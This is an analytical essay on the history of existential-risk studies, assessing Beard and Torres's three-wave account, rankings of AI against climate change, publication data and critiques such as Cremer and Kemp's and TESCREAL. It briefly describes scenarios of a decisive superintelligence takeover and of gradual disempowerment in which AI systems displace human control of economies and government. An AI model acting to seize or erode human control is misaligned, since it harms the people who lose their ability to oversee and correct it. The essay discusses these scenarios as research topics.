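According to Beard and Torres, earlier researchers focused on the most dramatic long-term dangers of AI, such as the control problem. Third-wave researchers added "medium-term" risks, which arise as increasingly powerful AI systems interact with society. These risks include deliberate misuse and do not depend on a superintelligence.

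Some also doubted that advanced AI was inevitable. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Beard and Torres ask why humanity could not stop research that would doom it, given that it has avoided collective suicide and a universal refusal to have children.

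The comparison is poor because humanity would die out from refusing to have children only if practically everyone refused, whereas a few dissenters are enough to build superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need wide agreement and some means of enforcement, which is difficult but not impossible. Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with a ban, because it applies only while development continues.

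### Slow routes to an AI catastrophe

Later researchers have developed both the systems approach and the concern with AI short of superintelligence. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) combines hazards and vulnerability with amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes a shock do far more damage than its direct impact, as when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in trade. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. For example, if people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and then suddenly stopped, it would warm very fast.

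Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable because it is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on technology that no one person fully understands. They compare interconnection to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder less likely to fall but means that one falling brings down the rest. They treat advanced AI as a hazard that companies and states create because they expect to gain money or power from it, and they think AI could destabilise economies and societies well before it matches human intelligence. Their framework helps organise these possibilities but gives no estimate of how likely each one is.

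The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Liu, Lauta and Maas make a similar point about small shocks and weak societies.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The harms reinforce one another. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment and assigns it no probability, but it shows how harms that researchers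 usually treat as AI ethics problems could add up to an existential risk. She hopes this will help reconcile the people who study the two subjects.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems replace people as workers and economic decision-makers, produce more and more of culture, and take over the work of government. Institutions may keep running efficiently while people lose the influence that once made those institutions serve them. The scenario does not require a final collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

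Making each machine safe would not be enough to prevent such an outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. In its example, AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy would therefore be to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met.

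Kasirzadeh may underestimate how people would react, and so may Kulveit's group. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenarios contain only positive feedback, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, and others may organise against them. Jedlička's term "social singularity" means an upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI, perhaps before it arrives.

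This criticism is reasonable and recalls the third wave's own doubts about technological inevitability, but it is slightly too strong. Citizens do resist in Kasirzadeh's scenario, although their resistance makes the surveillance worse. Kulveit's group also thinks that regulation and international coordination could avert the danger. Opposition would not necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička argues that it would open up more possible futures, including some with serious conflict.

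### Does AI still rank below the environment?

Effective altruists choose problems by how neglected, tractable and important they are. Beard and Torres think "importance" depends too much on a person's values, so they describe a way to divide it into three parts. Significance is how widely a risk would affect people, across the world and across generations. Urgency is how soon it would arrive. Ineluctability is how certain it is that civilisation will have to deal with the risk if it stays on its present course. This division still depends partly on values, because giving weight to later generations is a moral choice.

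Beard and Torres illustrate urgency by contrasting climate change, which is happening now, with self-replicating nanobots, which they thought unlikely to be possible for decades. They do not apply the rule to AI by name, but they conclude that it favours environmental and political problems over risks that are neglected and tractable but distant, speculative and avoidable. They had earlier called the control problem neglected and tractable. Torres had recently ranked AI higher in *Facing disaster* (2018), naming misaligned superhuman AI as one of three "Great Challenges" that deserve immediate attention, alongside environmental degradation and the spread of destructive technologies.

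For 2026, the result depends partly on when we expect superintelligence. 80,000 Hours reports in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that AI has progressed even faster than its staff anticipated in 2016, but that doesn't tell us when superintelligence will arrive. We can test the rule with two invented forecasts, a short one in which superintelligence arrives by 2030 and a long one in which it arrives around 2050.

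| Risk | Significance | Urgency | Ineluctability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, 2020 and 2026 | Global, for generations | Already happening | High |
| Superintelligence, seen from 2020 as distant | Global and possibly permanent | Low | Disputed |
| Superintelligence, 2026, short forecast | Global and possibly permanent | Very high | High unless people stop it |
| Superintelligence, 2026, long forecast | Global and possibly permanent | Moderate | Less certain |
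| AI misuse and gradual harm, 2026 | Global if the harms accumulate | Already happening | High |

In 2020, someone who thought superintelligence was distant could reasonably put climate change first. If the short forecast is right, AI is at least as urgent as climate change. Even on the long forecast, there are only about 24 years to prepare. In the gradual scenarios, it matters less when superintelligence arrives, because the harm can build up before then.

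AI's rank also depends on its ineluctability, so an early date alone does not put it first. If governments could easily halt dangerous development, AI would be urgent but avoidable, and climate change could stay ahead. If a halt would take a great political effort, civilisation would have to confront AI on its present course. Beard and Torres would need to apply the same standard to both risks. People could decline to build a superintelligence, but they could also stop burning fossil fuels, and that is no reason to think climate change can wait. The short forecast therefore moves AI up to the level of climate change or above it, provided that stopping AI would be about as hard as cutting emissions.

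The third wave's concern for living people does not change this result. That concern was a reason to neglect a superintelligence that might arrive after those people had died, but if the short forecast is right, most of the possible victims are already alive.

The three-part rule leaves out how likely a risk is to end in catastrophe. Someone could expect superintelligence in 2028 and still put climate change first, if they were confident that it would be safe. 80,000 Hours puts advanced AI first and climate change lower, partly because it considers climate change extremely damaging but unlikely to end civilisation. The rule doesn't account for that judgement, and scores both risks high on significance.

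The systems approach also makes it awkward to rank risks separately. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that we face a single global catastrophic risk, to which many things contribute. For instance, they expect farmers' growing use of AI to make the world more dependent on technology. If those AI systems failed during a harvest crisis driven by climate change, it would make little sense to ask whether AI or climate change caused the famine.

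## Does the three-wave history hold up?

Some of the chapter's details are wrong, and two of the mistakes affect its argument. Beard and Torres write that Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under an earlier name, in 2005. MIRI gives the year as 2000, when Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set it up as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The chapter's own notes cite a text the institute published in 2001.

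The institute's first goal was to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. This fits the chapter's account of the first wave, in which people came for the benefits of new technology and gradually noticed the dangers. It fits the account of the second wave less well, because the institute was working on AI risk years before effective altruism began to grow in about 2009. Beard and Torres say longtermists became interested in AI because the problem was neglected and tractable, but some probably worked on it because the people they learned from already did.

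Beard and Torres's other mistake is to say that the philosopher Nick Beckstead named the position "longtermism" in his 2013 doctoral thesis. The thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, does defend the idea, but the philosopher William MacAskill coined the word only in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*. The philosopher Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, credits MacAskill and Toby Ord jointly. Before 2017, people who held the view usually said they were interested in reducing existential risk.

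MacAskill had good reasons to want a separate word. Someone might work against extinction only for the sake of people alive today, while someone else might try to improve the far future by changing political institutions, without expecting to prevent a catastrophe. The idea was distinct, but for most of the 2010s its supporters had no name for it and used the first wave's vocabulary. Many of them would not have noticed a boundary between the first two waves at the time.

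The chapter makes a third, harmless mistake by calling the Foundational Research Institute "now-defunct", when it had only changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### Did the waves arrive in order?

The dates, most of them from the chapter itself, show that longtermism and the systems approach developed at the same time. The numbering of the waves suggests instead that the systems approach came later, as a response to longtermism.

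| Years | Longtermist work | Systems work and related approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | Beckstead's thesis (2013) | Baum founds the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011); Baum and Handoh on planetary boundaries (2014) |
| 2015–2017 | Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition (2015); the word "longtermism" (2017) | Torres on dangerous agents (2017) |
| 2018–2020 | Global Priorities Institute (2018); Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) | Avin and colleagues, and Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018); Kuhlemann on "unsexy" risks (2019) |

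Baum and Handoh published their paper three years before longtermism had a name. Beard and Torres end their history with their own approach, so the history can easily look like progress towards it, although they do not claim that the third wave replaced the second.

The chapter's structure strengthens that impression. Beard and Torres dwell on the limits of every earlier approach, but end their account of the third wave with two lessons for the rest of the field. They could easily have found limits in the third wave too. For instance, systems frameworks rarely include probabilities, so they give a funder little help in choosing between a grain reserve and a vaccine laboratory.

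Beard and Torres also credit Torres as the first to propose the study of "agential risk." They say the question of who would destroy the world became a serious topic only in 2017, although they acknowledge that John Leslie and Martin Rees had touched on it earlier. This doesn't mean the third wave didn't exist, but calling it one of the field's "two dominant" paradigms by 2020 seems generous, since they estimate that a large portion of the field's scholars, and maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

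### What the publication record shows

The three-wave history can be checked against publication data, which do not depend on anyone's memory of the field. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437. They removed irrelevant documents and those that shared few or no references with the rest, which left 1,105 for the main review, grouped into ten clusters.

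To form the clusters, they scored each pair of documents by the references the two share, giving less weight to references that many other documents cite. If only four documents in the set cite a book, any two of them gain a quarter of a point for sharing it. If 200 documents cite it, the gain is only 1/200. A shared citation of an obscure study of crop failure therefore counts for much more than a shared citation of Bostrom's 2002 paper, which makes the method good at finding specialists who read the same things.

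The field's output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The count includes some documents that mention these risks only in passing, but a separate collection that researchers sorted by hand shows the same trend. This supports Beard and Torres's claim that the field grew quickly in the years when effective altruists were funding it, though it can't show that the money caused the growth.

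Foundational texts and work on governance were more prominent up to 2010. Topics then spread more evenly, and a cluster on food security appeared in 2015. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change a close second, so the systems approach has not displaced AI. Jehn and colleagues add that Bostrom mentioned AI only in passing in 2002. This understates AI's role in the paper, which lists badly programmed superintelligence among its "bangs" and flawed superintelligence among its "shrieks".

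They also found a separate transhumanism cluster, with papers as recent as 2024. This fits the claim that the older waves never went away, but much of the cluster is about a different project. In 2010 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human psychology is a source of catastrophic risk, and that making people morally better by biological means would be acceptable if it were possible. Most of the cluster's other papers on enhancement respond to their argument. Bostrom saw enhancement as part of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, whereas these papers discuss it as a way to prevent one.

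The ten clusters are the wrong place to look for the three waves, because shared references track subject matter. A critic has to cite the work she attacks, and the method counts hostile and friendly citations alike. The "Foundations" cluster therefore contains Bostrom's 2002 definition and *Astronomical Waste*, from the first wave, along with Baum and Handoh's paper and the scheme by Avin's group, from the third. Effective altruism has no cluster and appears only as a minor theme.

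The method also left out some of the documents that matter most here. About half of the documents the search found had no link to the main group. They included Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative AI risk and the best-known critique of the field, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Jehn and colleagues say such documents either share few references with the rest or have faulty reference lists in OpenAlex. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom often, so a faulty list is the likelier explanation for their paper.

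The food-security cluster fits the three-wave scheme least well. Its researchers study how to feed people after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war has dimmed the sun, for example with protein from microbes. This work on vulnerability belongs to the third wave, but the researchers took their inspiration from the foundational texts and calculate the cost-effectiveness of their foods as an effective altruist would. The cluster seems to mix the four marks of a wave (definitions, values, classifications and methods). A proper test of the scheme would have readers code a sample of papers by these marks and see whether the four occur together.

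### One approach or three?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe one dominant approach rather than three waves. They first circulated the argument in 2021, and a later version appears after the three-wave history in the same anthology. Their "techno-utopian approach" rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, so it includes both of the first two waves. They think the field still has "no coherent alternative" to it, whereas Beard and Torres identify a third wave.

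They give two reasons. First, few people cite the rival frameworks, whereas Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them. Second, the rival frameworks sort risks in new ways without offering a new definition of existential risk. The second point is hard to dispute, because Beard and Torres admit that the third wave is less precise about its terms.

The publication data support Cremer and Kemp on influence. Jehn and colleagues identify the most prominent works as Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 collection he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Although Ord's book came out in 2020, they use it as the clearest example of the early habit of studying one hazard at a time, which suggests that the first two waves shared a method. But the people who have published most are Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, a specialist in food after catastrophes. A historian will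 therefore find more variety in researchers' daily work than in citations, which point to a single approach.

Cremer and Kemp care about this because they think the approach determines what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's later definition of existential catastrophe includes failure to reach a stable "technological maturity", so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree, but their evidence is thin. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, and another survey found that fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists. Neither survey asked the general public, and in studies of what people think about adding future lives, the answers depend on context and wording.

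Longtermists can answer the charge of extremism with MacAskill's definition, which makes the long-run future only *a* key moral priority. He reserves "strong longtermism" for the view that it is *the* key priority. Under the weaker view, you may still save your own child before two strangers, or spend ten dollars on a film. Cremer and Kemp direct much of their criticism at strong longtermism, though they are right that the field's most famous calculations depend on it.

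Ord replies that nobody has to settle the question of values yet. He thinks humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot identify threats to humanity's potential until they have some idea of what that potential is. This is a good objection to treating stagnation as a catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to work on extinction or nuclear winter, which Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone wants to avoid. They recommend studying the probability of such events separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

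Beard and Torres also suspect that the approach treats advanced technology as inevitable, and point out that Ord recommended research on safe general AI over delaying or stopping its development. MIRI is a counterexample. Transhumanists founded it to accelerate superintelligence, but it now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, and in 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to that end. This position is consistent with Bostrom's values, since he thought a delay would do very little harm compared with a failure, but it does not fit the three-wave scheme, in which doubts about technological inevitability belong to the third wave.

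Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, links the first two waves even more closely. In a 2023 paper on effective altruism's "strategic ambiguity", she argues that the movement presented itself to newcomers as a campaign against global poverty while its core pursued a transhumanist agenda, centred on AI, from the beginning. If she is right, the shift from poverty to the far future that Beard and Torres describe never happened. Yudkowsky's institute was founded early enough to support her argument, and Beard and Torres themselves trace the movement partly to a blog he co-founded in 2006. But the presence of the same people in both waves is weak evidence of a hidden plan, and many donors who paid for malaria nets surely just wanted to prevent malaria.

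Beard and Torres take much of their prehistory from the historian Thomas Moynihan, who starts in the Enlightenment and traces how people came to see that humans could go extinct and that nothing might replace us. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* links this to the thought that intelligent beings may be rare and alone among apparently lifeless worlds. Moynihan's history doesn't contradict the three waves, because he follows an idea rather than a research field. But it suggests that Bostrom defined an old worry more than he discovered a new one.

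So far, other researchers have mainly cited the three-wave history as a source on the field's origins. Cremer and Kemp cite it for Bostrom's role, and Jehn and colleagues cite it to show which works are important. Neither group organises its own account by waves. The two papers are also not fully independent of each other or of Beard and Torres. Kemp is an author of both, Beard and Torres thank him for comments on their paper, and Beard co-edited the anthology that contains Cremer and Kemp's critique. Jehn and colleagues' publication study also has a link to the longtermist side, because Open Philanthropy, a major funder of longtermist work, paid for it.

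### The co-authors go separate ways

Beard and Torres each published another history in 2023, and neither built it around the waves. Beard and Bronson organise theirs around the Doomsday Clock and write for politicians and activists as well as academics. They present the concerned scientists, whom Beard and Torres criticised in the earlier chapter for their simple models, as examples to follow. Jehn and colleagues draw a practical lesson from this history, noting that many people who had never heard of nuclear winter became gravely worried when they learned of it, which gave the disarmament movement a chance to press for change.

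Torres had meanwhile become one of longtermism's fiercest critics. In a 2021 *Aeon* essay, Torres called it the world's most dangerous secular credo and warned that people who compare present suffering with an astronomical future could excuse almost anything. Torres cited Bostrom's remark about "mere ripples" as evidence, and doubts that the Future of Humanity Institute's restriction to morally permissible methods would hold once the numbers become large enough.

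In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres divides history by what people thought could kill everyone. The turning points are the second law of thermodynamics in the 1850s, nuclear weapons after 1945, the evidence for natural catastrophes in the 1980s and 1990s, and a fear since about 2000 that the worst dangers are still to come. Only the last coincides with a wave.

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru went further and grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. They trace this "bundle" to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. They treat the first two waves as a single ideology, and the tone has changed completely. This is hard to reconcile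 with the conclusion that Torres and Beard kept in the 2024 chapter, that both longtermism and the systems approach "offer valuable insights".

The acronym captures a real overlap of people, ideas and money, but it is less useful for predicting what those people want. MIRI clearly belongs in the bundle, yet it wants the race to build superintelligence to stop. Gebru and Torres treat those who fear superintelligence and those who rush to build it as two camps within one ideology, because both expect it to decide humanity's future. That may fairly describe their beliefs, but the difference between the camps matters more to a government deciding whether to allow the next training run. The three-wave scheme can at least include people who share a background and disagree.

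### How the forecasts turned out

Beard and Torres end with three "rough-hewn thoughts" about the future. The first is that existential risk would attract more scholars and more public attention. They were right, but they expected the attention to come from increasingly frequent disasters. Their long list of these includes wildfires, pandemics and cyberterrorism, but not AI. According to MIRI, the success of ChatGPT set off a much wider discussion of extinction in 2023. By 2026, heads of government as well as philosophers were discussing the danger from AI.

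A disaster can even pull researchers away from the field. Publications dipped in 2020 while work on pandemics increased, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to COVID-19. They also report some progress with governments. The United Nations' Pact for the Future mentioned existential risks in 2024, and an American law led the research organisation RAND to assess six kinds of global catastrophe.

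The forecast left out how fragile the field's funding and institutions were. Crary reports that groups tied to effective altruism came to direct more than $400 million a year, with pledges in the tens of billions. The company of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent backers, collapsed in November 2022. In April 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded and which was the field's first academic home. The field has continued without it, and the closure is little evidence of the merit of his ideas either way.

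The second forecast was that new risks would appear, either because people create them or scientists discover them. This was almost bound to come true, since Beard and Torres set no date and did not define what counts as new. Researchers have since named "global catastrophic infrastructure loss", in which electrical grids fail worldwide, and "global catastrophic food failure", a worldwide shortfall of at least 5% over a period of years, but solar storms and failed harvests are old dangers. The scenarios of gradual harm from AI are more plausibly new. The third wave's theory also makes new risks harder to count, because if a catastrophe needs a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure, every new combination of the three could count as another risk.

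The third forecast, that the field would become more diverse, was partly a hope. The field's topics have multiplied, but Jehn and colleagues estimate that around 75% of its authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. They used software to infer gender from first names, with only two genders as options, and they pooled many years of work, so the figures are rough and may not reflect any recent improvement.

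Beard and Torres expected a better gender balance to weaken the field's preference for utilitarian calculation, because a reanalysis of 40 studies found that men gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than women did. Answers to laboratory dilemmas are weak evidence of how scholars will estimate risk, and the field has not yet changed enough to test the idea.

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada add a substantial share, and very little comes from outside rich countries. Many of the most prolific authors have worked at just four American or British institutes, including the Future of Humanity Institute, so it is hard for people who live elsewhere to get started.
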